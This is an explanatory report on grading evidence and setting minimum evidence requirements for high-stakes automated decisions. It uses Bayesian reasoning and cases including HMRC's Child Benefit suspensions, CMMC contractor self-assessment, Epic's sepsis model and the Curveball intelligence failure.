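# Evidence tiers and minimum evidence requirements for high-stakes automated decisions

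## What an evidence tier is, and where a minimum applies

An evidence tier is a grade based on how thoroughly someone has checked the evidence behind a claim, and who checked it. A minimum evidence requirement sets the lowest tier a decision may rest on, and the least evidence needed within that tier. Both matter most for high-stakes automated decisions, which software makes or largely determines, and which can seriously harm a person or are hard to reverse. Typical cases are stopping a benefit, rejecting a job applicant and refusing a loan.

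A hypothetical benefits agency buys fraud-detection software that suspends payments to any claimant it flags. The vendor claims that at most 1 in 100 suspensions is wrong, where "wrong" means that the person was entitled to the money. The agency cannot tell from the product itself whether this is true, so it has to rely on evidence, which can vary widely in strength.

| Tier | Definition | Evidence that at most 1 in 100 suspensions is wrong |
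|---|---|---|
| Self-attested | The evidence rests only on the word of the party the claim is about | The vendor's sales document gives the figure and summarises the vendor's own tests |
| Single-source | The evidence rests on one source other than that party | A neighbouring agency that uses the software writes that fewer than 1 in 100 of its suspensions turned out wrong |
| Corroborated | Two or more sources that do not depend on each other support the claim | A university group, working from appeal records in another region, also arrives at a figure below 1 in 100 |
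| Independently verified | A competent party with no stake in the result has checked the claim directly | An audit office draws suspensions at random, reinvestigates each one and counts the errors |
| Adversarially tested | The claim has survived a stated effort by skilled people to make it fail | Testers with full access spend several weeks looking for conditions that push the error rate above 1 in 100, such as a broken data feed or claimants who share a name, and find none |

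In this scale, a source is the person, organisation or record where a piece of evidence originated, so a newspaper that reprints the vendor's figure does not count as a new source.

### What counts as a claim

A claim is a statement about a system or a case that can be true or false. Much of what developers say about their products does not meet this definition. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) defined verifiable claims as statements that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely to be true, and said that claims about AI development are often too vague to assess with public information.

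The benefits vendor does better than most because its claim has a number and a denominator. To see why the denominator matters, suppose the software screens 100,000 claimants and suspends 1,000 of them. If at most 1 in 100 suspensions is wrong, at most 10 people lose money they should have had. If the vendor had said instead that the software is "99% accurate", that could be true even if all 1,000 suspensions were wrong, as long as the software was right to leave the other 99,000 people alone.

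Even a precise claim holds only for a particular version of the system, population and period. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, attaches each claim to a "configured system": the model together with its data, permissions, safeguards and setting. Evidence then supports the claim only under the conditions tested. The method is a specification, and Srivastava reports no empirical validation of it. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, uses the term "claim drift" for moving from a claim the evidence supports to a stronger one it does not. The benefits vendor's claim would drift if the vendor measured 1 wrong suspension in 100 on last year's closed cases from one region, then quoted that figure for the whole country. Stanford HAI's guide for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI*, reduces the check to three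 questions: what the claim is, what the test covered, and whether the two match. The agency should ask these before it asks about tiers, because even high-tier evidence is of little use if it concerns a different claim.

### What a piece of evidence is worth

Probability theory offers a way to compare evidence from different tiers. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

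likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

Bayes' rule then gives the effect on belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all vendors who could make the 1-in-100 claim would be right. The odds before any evidence are then 1 to 1. Every vendor for whom the claim is true would assert it, and so would 90% of those for whom it is false, because asserting it takes little effort and helps sales. The ratio is 1.00 ÷ 0.90, or 1.11. A vendor's assertion therefore changes the odds to 1.11 to 1, which raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to only 53%.

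An independent check shifts the probability more. If 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones pass it, the ratio for a pass is 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75, which raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 83%. Since 5% of true claims and 80% of false ones fail, the ratio for a fail is about 0.06, which lowers the probability from 50% to 6%.

How much the agency can conclude from a pass also depends on the starting odds and the quality of the check. If only 1 claim in 10 of this kind is true, the same pass raises the probability to about 35%, so the claim is still more likely false than true. An auditor with no stake in the result can also run a poor check. If the auditor is so lenient that 80% of false claims pass, the ratio falls to 1.19, and a pass raises the probability from 50% to only 54%, hardly more than the vendor's word did.

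### Why the order of the tiers needs an argument

The five tiers are based on different properties of evidence rather than different amounts of one property. Self-attested and single-source evidence differ in who provides the evidence. Corroboration depends on how many separate sources there are, independent verification on who does the check and how directly they do it, and adversarial testing on the method. A piece of evidence can therefore rank high in one respect and low in another. If the vendor pays its own staff to attack the software for six months and reports that they failed, the method is adversarial but the evidence is still self-attested. The tier names alone don't determine whether that report is worth more or less than two agencies' separate impressions.

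Several recent schemes keep these properties apart. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) records where evidence comes from (its basis) separately from its strength, which limits the verdicts the evidence may settle. Srivastava grades the producer of evidence on four levels of independence, from the team that built the system to an outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome, but cautions that "Independence qualifies evidence; it does not make it correct." The framework uses a separate scale for how well a safeguard has been shown to work.

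Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, grade evidence about released AI agents (software that plans and acts through tools) on a ladder that comes close to the five tiers. Each step earns a credit, by which the scheme multiplies the rating of a capability:

- documentation: 0.50
- code or configuration: 0.70 in most cases
- the developer's own test runs, after an integrity check: 0.85
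- a published test suite that anyone can re-run: 0.95
- tests in the assessor's own environment: 1.00
- tests by a party independent of both developer and assessor: 1.00

Naik and colleagues deliberately made the last two credits equal. They want the credit to reflect how strongly someone checked a rating, and they treat who did the checking as a separate matter that counts only as a condition for the highest level. They also call the credits uncalibrated conventions. The numbers rank evidence and are not probabilities that a rating is right, so the ratio of 0.85 to 0.50 is not a likelihood ratio.

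"Corroborated" also means different things in different fields. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes corroborative verification in engineering as combining mutually consistent results from several different methods, such as mathematical modelling and testing. A single team could run all of these methods. On the five-tier scale, that team still counts as one source, and its results are still self-attested if it belongs to the vendor, even though agreement between different methods can rule out errors that a second opinion would miss.

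The order of the tiers is best treated as a hypothesis about likelihood ratios. One tier should rank above another if its evidence usually separates true claims from false ones better, and this has to be argued for each pair of adjacent tiers.

No recognised standard appears to define exactly these five tiers, so this report uses them as a working scale. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), a review of bias and verification in AI, finds no shared framework for what the levels of evidence in AI verification entail, and compares the situation to medicine before it had standard hierarchies of evidence. The Agent Maturity Compass (AMC), an open-source industry tool, has four tiers in a similar order. It gives an agent's own claims a weight of 0.4 and behaviour observed in adversarial tests a weight of 1.1, but Naik and colleagues note that the tool has no published validation. Older fields have loosely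 similar scales. Medicine grades studies largely by their design, security certification grades the rigour of an evaluation, and auditing separates limited from reasonable assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels similar to those used in auditing.

### What a minimum requirement contains

A usable minimum needs to specify the number of cases as well as the tier. An audit office that reinvestigates 20 suspensions and finds no error has reached the fourth tier, but 20 cases cannot support a claim that the error rate is below 1 in 100. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no error in n randomly drawn cases is (1 − p) raised to the power n. With 20 cases, that chance is above 5% for any error rate below about 14 in 100. To bring it below 5% for an error rate of 1 in 100, the office needs 299 cases without an error, the figure Srivastava also gives.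 (A claim of 1 in 1,000 would need 2,995.) The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and come from the software's ordinary work. A complete minimum for the benefits agency might therefore be independent verification with no error in at least 299 randomly drawn suspensions.

The agency should fix the threshold before the test. Otherwise it can see a result of 3 in 100 and then decide that this is acceptable. Srivastava makes setting the threshold in advance a rule, and adds a useful third category between support and refutation for claims that are "unresolved" because the evidence is inadequate. Evidence that falls short of the minimum gives the agency no grounds to rely on the vendor's claim, but it does not show that the claim is false.

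A minimum also works as a gate, so strength elsewhere cannot make up for a failure to meet it. *AgentStripes*, for example, computes a score for each agent and separately sets caps based on basic requirements, safeguards and whether anyone has demonstrated the safety behaviours in actual runs. The agent's level, from 0 to 7, is the lower of the level its score earns and the lowest cap. In a worked example, an invented agent scores enough for level 4 but ends at level 2 because nobody has demonstrated its safety behaviours in a run.

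The minimum evidence required depends on how much harm a mistake would do. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, recommends a mix of internal and independent evaluation and says that independent evaluation may be necessary for the riskiest systems.

### The system and the case

The system-level minimum is the evidence that the agency needs before it may use a system for a kind of decision, such as suspending payments. The case-level minimum is the evidence that the agency needs about one person or transaction before the system may act. It applies each time the software flags a claimant.

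Meeting one requirement does not meet the other. Suppose that the vendor's claim is true, and that 10 of the 1,000 suspended claimants were entitled to their money. The agency cannot identify those 10 from the audit that established the error rate. It needs evidence about the individuals, such as a tenancy record, a reply to a letter or an employer's confirmation. Conversely, the agency can learn very little about the other 999 claimants from a thorough file on one.

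The tiers apply at both levels, but different parties fill the roles. For the claim "this person has moved abroad", the claimant's own statement is self-attested. A border record is a single source, and a school's confirmation that the children have left would corroborate it. If the software raises its flag from the border record alone, the flag and the record together count as one source.

A case-level minimum protects people most when the system-level claim is false. This happened when HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, used the Home Office's international travel data to look for people who had moved abroad but still received Child Benefit. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC ran a pilot in 2024 and scaled the scheme up from August 2025, opening an initial 23,794 enquiries. *HMRC warning* (Laleye,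 2025) cites a parliamentary answer that 14,994 of the 23,794 suspended cases (63%) had been found eligible by 30 November 2025. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that more than 17,000 families had their benefit wrongly suspended, and that the travel records included unused airline bookings.

A booking is weak evidence of emigration, and in these cases HMRC stopped the payments before anyone had asked the family. HMRC then changed its process so that it would contact parents and give them a month to confirm that they still lived in the country before any suspension, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*. This is a modest case-level minimum. The scheme restarted in March 2026 with changes and under what the National Audit Office calls a more controlled "hypercare"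 approach.

American law has had a rule of this kind since the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which covers cases where agencies compare databases to find people who should not be receiving a benefit. Before the Social Security Administration takes adverse action against someone based on a computer match, it must independently verify the data and give the person advance notice (Social Security Administration, 1997). An internal Data Integrity Board can waive the verification. People must also have an opportunity to contest the information (Congressional Research Service, *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection*). The Act's requirement to "independently verify" is weaker than the similarly named tier, because the agency that would stop the payment does the checking itself.

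## Self-attested evidence

Self-attested evidence is stronger when the party would have been less likely to make the claim if it were false. The benefits vendor's sales document is weak evidence because its likelihood ratio is only 1.11, meaning the vendor would have been almost as likely to make the claim if it were false. The same 1-in-100 figure can be much stronger evidence if the vendor loses something by getting it wrong.

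### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and is not bound by it, and the receiver cannot check it. In the standard model, from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, and the receiver then acts on it. Crawford and Sobel found that the message can convey less as the two parties' interests diverge, and nothing beyond a certain point.

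In their best-known example, quality lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The agency wants to act on the true value, while the vendor wants it to act as if quality were higher by a fixed amount, b. Suppose b is 0.1. The vendor cannot credibly report an exact value, because the agency would expect some exaggeration and discount for it, and the vendor would then exaggerate more. At most two messages remain credible: "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The agency assumes the middle of the range it hears, so 0.15 or 0.65. A vendor at exactly 0.3 would like the agency to assume 0.4, which is equally far from both, and every other vendor prefers the message that is true of it. In general, N different messages can be credible only if

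2N(N − 1)b < 1

Once b, the gap between the vendor's interests and the agency's, reaches 0.25, the vendor cannot credibly send even two distinct messages, and the agency learns nothing. The gap is even wider for a vendor that wants the sale whatever its error rate, so giving a precise figure does not make its claim more credible.

A vendor's claim is stronger evidence when the vendor faces a penalty if it is false. Suppose the contract says how an auditor will sample suspensions, and requires the vendor to repay more than the purchase price if over 1 in 100 is wrong. With invented numbers, 95% of vendors whose claim is true would still sign (a few fear an unlucky sample), but only 30% of those whose claim is false would. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2, so a signature raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 76%, compared with 53% for the sales document.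 The penalty works only because the audit is likely to expose a false claim and the claim is specific enough to be false, unlike a promise of "industry-leading accuracy".

Self-attested evidence is also strong when it goes against the speaker's interest. If the vendor reports 4 wrong suspensions in 100, the agency has little reason to suspect the true figure is lower.

### When silence is informative

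Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, 1981) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981) studied sellers who can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. Suppose five vendors wrongly suspend 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 claimants in every 100 suspensions, and the agency knows the five rates but not which vendor has which. If all five stay silent, the agency assumes each has the average rate, 3. The vendors with rates of 1 and 2 look better if they publish, so they do. The average among the silent vendors is now 4, so the vendor with a rate of 3 publishes. The average then rises to 4.5, so the vendor with a rate of 4 publishes. Only the worst vendor is still silent, and the agency can infer that its rate is 5.

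This "unravelling" needs several conditions:

- The agency knows that the vendor has the figure. A vendor that never measured its error rate has nothing to disclose.
- The agency can check what vendors publish. Otherwise a published figure is cheap talk again.
- Publishing costs little. If it costs a vendor as much as looking worse by 0.6 in 100, the vendor at 4 gains only 0.5 by publishing and keeps quiet, so silence means either 4 or 5.
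- The agency notices the silence and holds it against the vendor.

People often do not meet the last condition. In laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021), senders mostly withheld unfavourable values, and receivers were not sceptical enough about senders who said nothing.

### Self-scored security in US defence contracts

The US Defense Department relied on self-attestation for years before deciding that it was not enough. Many of the department's about 200,000 suppliers hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as technical drawings, which they must protect even though it is not secret. According to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office, the department has required 110 security measures for CUI since 2016, but its Inspector General found in 2019 that companies did not implement them consistently.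 Some of the nine contractors the Inspector General examined did not scan their networks for vulnerabilities or fix serious ones, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*.

Contractors scored themselves against the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171. Each contractor started with 110 points and lost 1, 3 or 5 for each requirement it did not meet, so a score could be negative. The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) assigned these scores a confidence level of "Low" because the contractors had generated them themselves.

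John Ellis of the Defense Contract Management Agency said that only 25% of companies met all 110 requirements in about 300 government assessments, Federal News Network reported. The other 75% may have reported their own scores honestly, since a company can report a score below 110. The size of any overstatement is unknown because no official figures comparing each company's self-score with an assessor's later score appear to be public.

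The US Department of Defense's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) bases the kind of check on the sensitivity of the information a contractor handles, but the department has suspended most of the outside checks.

| Level | Information | Security requirements | Check under the full programme | What new contracts may require now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year | Self-assessment every year |
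| 2 | CUI | 110 | Accredited outside assessor every three years if the CUI is defence-related, otherwise self-assessment | Self-assessment every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | 110, plus 24 more | Government assessors every three years | No Level 3 assessment |

The exception for self-assessment at Level 2 was narrow. The department expected 35% of its suppliers to need an outside assessor at that level and only 2% to qualify for self-assessment, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025).

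Phase 1 of the programme, which centres on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. Phase 2 would have brought in outside assessors a year later, but the Department of War suspended it on 13 July 2026. In a memo of 3 September, the department told contracting officers to remove third-party requirements from solicitations and existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. The pause was still in effect on 18 November, when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee, MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports. Phase 1 therefore remains in force. The 110 requirements still apply, and the department enforces them through self-assessments and a limited number of government-led assessments.

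A false score remains a legal risk. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly submits a false claim for federal payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced that two related aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, would pay $13 million without admitting liability. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) describes allegations that consultants had told ILC dozens of controls were missing, and that its scores would have been −59 and 21, but it reported neither. ILC's former security director brought the case and will receive $2.35 million. The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government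 did not need to point to a specific attack or data breach.

Whether this deters false scores depends mostly on the chance of detection. If a company gains a sum by lying and must pay m times that sum when caught, lying is profitable on average whenever the chance of detection is below 1/m. The ILC settlement was for twice the government's loss. If that loss equals the company's gain, lying becomes unprofitable when the chance of detection exceeds 50%, or 33% at the full triple damages. Legal fees and lost contracts lower these thresholds. Still, Arnold & Porter count only 17 settlements since the Justice Department began its cyber-fraud initiative in 2021, and whistleblowers started 11 of them. Nobody knows how many false scores went undetected, but a company may reasonably think it will escape detection if none of its employees is likely to report it.

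In the same case, the government alleged that ILC Astrospace had posted no assessment in the department's database, which made it ineligible for contracts. If so, the missing assessment was as informative as a bad score, and whoever awarded the contracts did not act on it.

Since the pause, some companies have volunteered better evidence, much as Grossman and Milgrom's theory predicts. In its press release *CMMC Phase II Is Suspended* (2026), the circuit-board maker San Francisco Circuits contrasts its independent assessment with suppliers' self-assessments. Most respondents to a survey by Redspin, which sells such assessments, already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. But cost keeps the unravelling from being complete. One five-person firm told the House subcommittee that it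 had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessor and any fixes. Its lack of a certificate is much weaker evidence about its security than the same lack would be at a large contractor.

### The Epic sepsis model

Self-attested figures can mislead even if nobody lies. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documentation. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

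*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 12% involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%).

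Epic objected that the study left out the local tuning hospitals should do before they switch the model on. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), which covered more than 77,000 hospitalisations at the same centre, suggests a deeper problem with timing. The model's AUC was 0.62 on scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to about chance on scores that also came before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, for instance by ordering a blood culture. Much of the model's signal seems to have come from clinicians' own response to suspected sepsis.

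Across nine hospitals, Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where patients had more cancer and other illnesses. In a randomised trial in one emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found that staff who saw the alerts gave antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for staff who did not. An alert can evidently speed up care even if its model predicts poorly. All these results concern the original model, which Epic has since revised.

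Epic may well have reported its figure honestly but measured something different from what hospitals needed to know, since an AUC depends on how the developer defines sepsis and which hours it counts. A penalty for lying would not have corrected the figure. Hospitals needed someone to run the model on their own patients.

### How much AI evaluation comes from developers

EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* collects published test results for thousands of AI models and records who produced them. In its worked example, a flagship model, 31% of the results came from the developer and 69% from third parties, though in some test categories every result came from one side. The split may differ for other models. Across the collection, only about 3% of scores come with complete documentation of how the evaluator set up the test. An outsider would struggle to repeat most of the other tests,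 whether the developer or a third party ran them.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compared 186 release reports by developers with 183 evaluations from other sources. It found that developers' reporting on matters such as bias and environmental impact was sparse and had declined in some areas. Third parties covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but they could not supply facts that only the developer knows, such as where training data came from.

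EvalEval warns users of these records not to treat a missing value as a low score. This advice is sound as long as nobody knows whether the developer ran the test, because then the first condition for unravelling fails. If a regulator made developers list every test they had run, a missing result for a listed test would be much more suspicious.

### A signed statement against a casual opinion

The tier names imply that any outside source is stronger evidence than the party's own word. Suppose the agency wants to know whether a claimant still lives in the country. She signs a statement that she does, under a law that punishes knowingly false answers with prison. A neighbour, asked in passing, says he thinks she is still around. The five-tier scale classes her statement as self-attested and his remark as single-source.

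In this invented example, 98% of claimants who still live in the country would sign the statement, and so would 15% of those who have left. The likelihood ratio is about 6.5, so a signature raises the probability that the claimant still lives there from 50% to 87%. The neighbour would vouch for 80% of those who stayed. He pays little attention, so he would also vouch for 50% of those who left. His likelihood ratio is 1.6, which makes his word much weaker evidence than the signed statement and raises the probability from 50% to only 62%.

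The result reverses if claimants believe that nobody checks. If 70% of those who have left would sign anyway, the ratio for a signature drops to 1.4 and the neighbour's remark is slightly better evidence. The value of a signature also depends on what the signer knows. The claimant knows where she lives, but a vendor's chief executive who signs a statement that at most 1 in 100 suspensions is wrong may not know whether it is true, and a law against knowingly false statements does not cover honest mistakes. So single-source evidence outranks self-attestation only if the outside source is well enough informed, or the party risks little enough by making a false statement. An agency that sets a minimum could reasonably accept a signed statement about something the signer knows at first hand, if it checks some of those statements.

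### The case for self-attestation

Self-attestation is cheaper and faster than outside assessment, and the difference matters most to small organisations. When it suspended Phase 2, the Defense Department cited Small Business Administration estimates that certification costs a small firm $593,800 if it needs an outside assessor and about $388,600 if it can assess itself, a saving of about a third. The rest presumably pays for meeting and documenting the requirements, which the firm must do either way. Outside assessors can also be scarce, and GAO criticised the department for not planning for a shortage. EU law also accepts self-assessment for many high-risk systems under the AI Act and for low-risk products under the Cybersecurity Act.

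The department's review asked companies about "leveraging and optimizing self-attestation capabilities", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026). Matthew Travis, who heads the body that accredits CMMC assessors, took the opposite view in *The Cyber AB Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance*, writing that "there is absolutely no substitute for third-party verification". His organisation depends on demand for that verification, so he has an interest in making this claim.

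The strongest argument for asking a party for evidence about itself is that it often knows the most, but it may not report what it knows accurately. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Better IT Dashboard Investment Risk Ratings* (2026) reports that GAO compared federal agencies' own risk ratings for 53 large IT projects with ratings it derived from the agencies' risk documents. The two matched for 27 projects. GAO found more risk than the agency had declared in 24, and less in only 2, even though the agencies already had the information in their files. Some of the gap came from neglect, since agencies had not updated 21 of the ratings on time. But if carelessness were the only cause, the errors should have fallen more evenly on both sides.

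This suggests keeping self-attestation and checking a random sample of it. The deterrence calculation gives a rough sample size. If the penalty for a false statement is 20 times the gain, and checks always expose lies, an agency needs to check only slightly more than 1 statement in 20 to make lying unprofitable on average. At double damages, it would have to check more than half.

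## Single-source and corroborated evidence

A second source supports a claim only if it could have disagreed with the first. Suppose a border record indicates that a claimant has moved abroad, and the agency then finds the same information in a housing database. If the housing office copied its entry from the border record, the two would match even if the border record was wrong. A letter from the claimant's children's school is more useful, because the school could have replied that the children were still attending class.

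The chance that a second source disagrees must also depend on whether the claim is true. A source that answers at random contradicts the first source half the time whether the claim is true or false, so its agreement provides no evidence either.

### What agreement is worth

Likelihood ratios multiply when sources err independently, meaning that a mistake by one source makes a mistake by the other no more likely. Take two sources that each confirm a claim with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.20 if it is false. One confirmation has a ratio of 4.75. If the two err independently, the ratio for both confirming is

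(0.95 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.20) = 0.9025 ÷ 0.04 = 22.6

If the second source merely copies the first, both confirm whenever the first one does, and the ratio stays at 4.75.

An agency often doesn't know whether one source copied the other. If c is the probability of copying, the ratio for two confirmations becomes

[c × 0.95 + (1 − c) × 0.95²] ÷ [c × 0.20 + (1 − c) × 0.20²]

| Chance that the second source copied the first | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true, starting from 50% |
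|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.6 | 96% |
| 10% | 16.2 | 94% |
| 50% | 7.7 | 89% |
| 100% | 4.75 | 83% |

Even a 10% chance that one source copied the other reduces the likelihood ratio by more than a quarter. Copying raises the rate at which the sources agree on a true claim only from 90% to 95%, but it raises the rate at which they agree on a false claim from 4% to 20%.

If the first source confirms the claim and the second denies it, the combined ratio is 4.75 × (0.05 ÷ 0.80), or 0.30, which lowers the probability from 50% to 23%. The chance of copying doesn't reduce the weight of the denial, because a source that copied the first would also have confirmed the claim.

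Several weak sources can be worth less than one good one. The neighbour's statement supporting the claimant had a likelihood ratio of 1.6, and the claimant's own signed statement had one of 6.5. The agency would need four such neighbours, each with an independently formed opinion, to match the claimant's statement. On the five-tier scale, however, two neighbours would already count as corroboration and rank above her statement.

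### Curveball

US intelligence agencies mistook one informant for several before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball" claimed that Iraq was producing biological weapons in mobile laboratories. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. In a joint estimate in October 2002, the US agencies expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons and attributed the information about mobile laboratories to multiple sources.

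A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that this part of the estimate depended almost entirely on Curveball. Three other informants had supplied one report each. The DIA had declared one of them a fabricator five months before the estimate, but it never withdrew his report, so analysts used it again. Another took back his statement in 2003. Inspectors found no mobile weapons laboratories after the invasion, and the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that Curveball was not in Iraq at some of the times he claimed to have worked on weapons there.

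A hundred reports from one man are no stronger evidence than one very thorough interview with him, because he could have invented them all. American officials also had little chance to judge him, because the foreign intelligence service refused them direct access. The DIA considered itself a conduit and did not try to check his honesty. It left that to analysts, who could only judge whether his story was consistent and technically plausible.

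Satellite images contradicted Curveball's account by showing a wall across the route he said the mobile laboratories took. The analysts set the images aside and speculated that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive them. When images didn't show a mobile facility that another informant had described, the analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding it. If analysts treat both a sighting and the lack of one as consistent with a claim, they can't use the images as evidence for or against it.

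In May 2003 the CIA cited two captured trailers as evidence of the weapons programme. Curveball recognised parts in photographs of them as similar to those he had described, which amounted to using him to corroborate his own account. Inspectors later judged that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. By then Secretary of State Colin Powell had presented the claim about biological weapons to the UN Security Council. According to the National Security Archive, both major official US investigations found that the claim relied mainly on information obtained indirectly from Curveball.

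### NATO's two grades

NATO's grading system, which developed from a British naval scheme called the Admiralty code, rates the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of its information. An analyst gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information, such as B2 or E1.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
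| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The grades for a source and its information can differ because a reliable source may pass on a rumour, and an unreliable one may be right. The estimate on Iraq blurred this distinction when it called Curveball "credible". The agencies apparently meant that his information was technically plausible, but a lay reader would have thought they were vouching for the man. With separate grades, the agencies might have given him an F and his information a 2 or 3.

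An analyst can award a 1 only if certain that the information comes from a different source than what is already on file. Under this rule, none of Curveball's reports could have confirmed another. But the scale has no grade for two sources that are probably but not certainly separate, which is the usual situation and the one the copying calculation describes.

Experiments suggest that analysts do not apply the grades consistently. In *Quantitative Interpretation of Two Qualitative Scales Used to Rate Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975), US Army officers converted grades into probabilities. Their answers differed widely, and the number influenced them more than the letter. *Meta-informational Cue Inconsistency and Judgment of Information Accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments, in which 25 and 27 professional intelligence analysts used the grades to judge how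 likely information was to be accurate. As the letter and the number diverged, as in A5, the analysts agreed less with one another and with their own earlier answers for the same combination. The samples are small, but this inconsistency is a problem for the system because a second grade adds most when it differs from the first.

### When agreement is too good to be true

Sources that don't copy one another can also be wrong together if they share a fault. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works out how a shared fault affects unanimous evidence. One of its examples is the identity parade, in which a witness tries to pick out the perpetrator from a row of people that includes the police's suspect.

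Gunn and colleagues took their error rates from experiments with simulated crimes. In a fair identity parade, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time. When the perpetrator is absent, witnesses still pick somebody 80% of the time, so they choose an innocent suspect in a row of six about 13.3% of the time. In a biased parade, such as one where only the suspect fits the description, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Gunn and colleagues assumed that a parade is biased for all the witnesses or for none, and that the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent.

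If no identity parade is ever biased, each extra identification raises the probability of guilt, and three are enough to reach 98%. If 1 parade in 100 is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability to 95%. The figures imply that it peaks at about 94% with three witnesses and falls to 59% with ten. If only 1 parade in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

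Confidence falls because fair parades rarely produce long runs of agreement. Even if the suspect is guilty, all ten of ten witnesses would pick him in only about 1 in 700 fair parades, compared with 1 in 3 biased ones. Ten identifications are therefore strong evidence of a biased parade, in which the witnesses provide no information about guilt. Gunn and colleagues found a similar idea in ancient Jewish law, which required a defendant in a capital case to be acquitted if the judges unanimously found him guilty.

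The fall is steep because eyewitnesses are so unreliable. With better sources it is much gentler, but a shared fault still limits what agreement can prove. Suppose that with probability f a fault makes every source confirm the claim, whatever the truth. Then all of them will confirm a false claim at least that often, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed

1 ÷ f

With a 1% chance of such a fault, the combined ratio stays below 100 however many sources agree. Five of the agency's sources, each with a ratio of 4.75, would have a combined ratio of about 2,400 if they erred independently. A 1% chance of a shared fault reduces that to 75, and with ten sources it falls to 60. Once several sources agree, the agency would gain more by looking for a shared fault than by adding another source.

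### Databases that share a record

Government databases often copy names, addresses and dates from one another, so matching records may all come from a single source. Suppose a clerk types a wrong departure date into a population register, and the tax, housing and benefits databases copy it. Software that suspends a payment when three databases agree would then stop the claimant's payment because of one typing error.

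To avoid this, developers need to record where each entry originated and count origins instead of databases. If they cannot trace an entry, they can assume some chance of copying, as in the calculation above. Two databases that misspell a street name in the same way probably have a common origin, but a matching correct spelling is only weak evidence of one.

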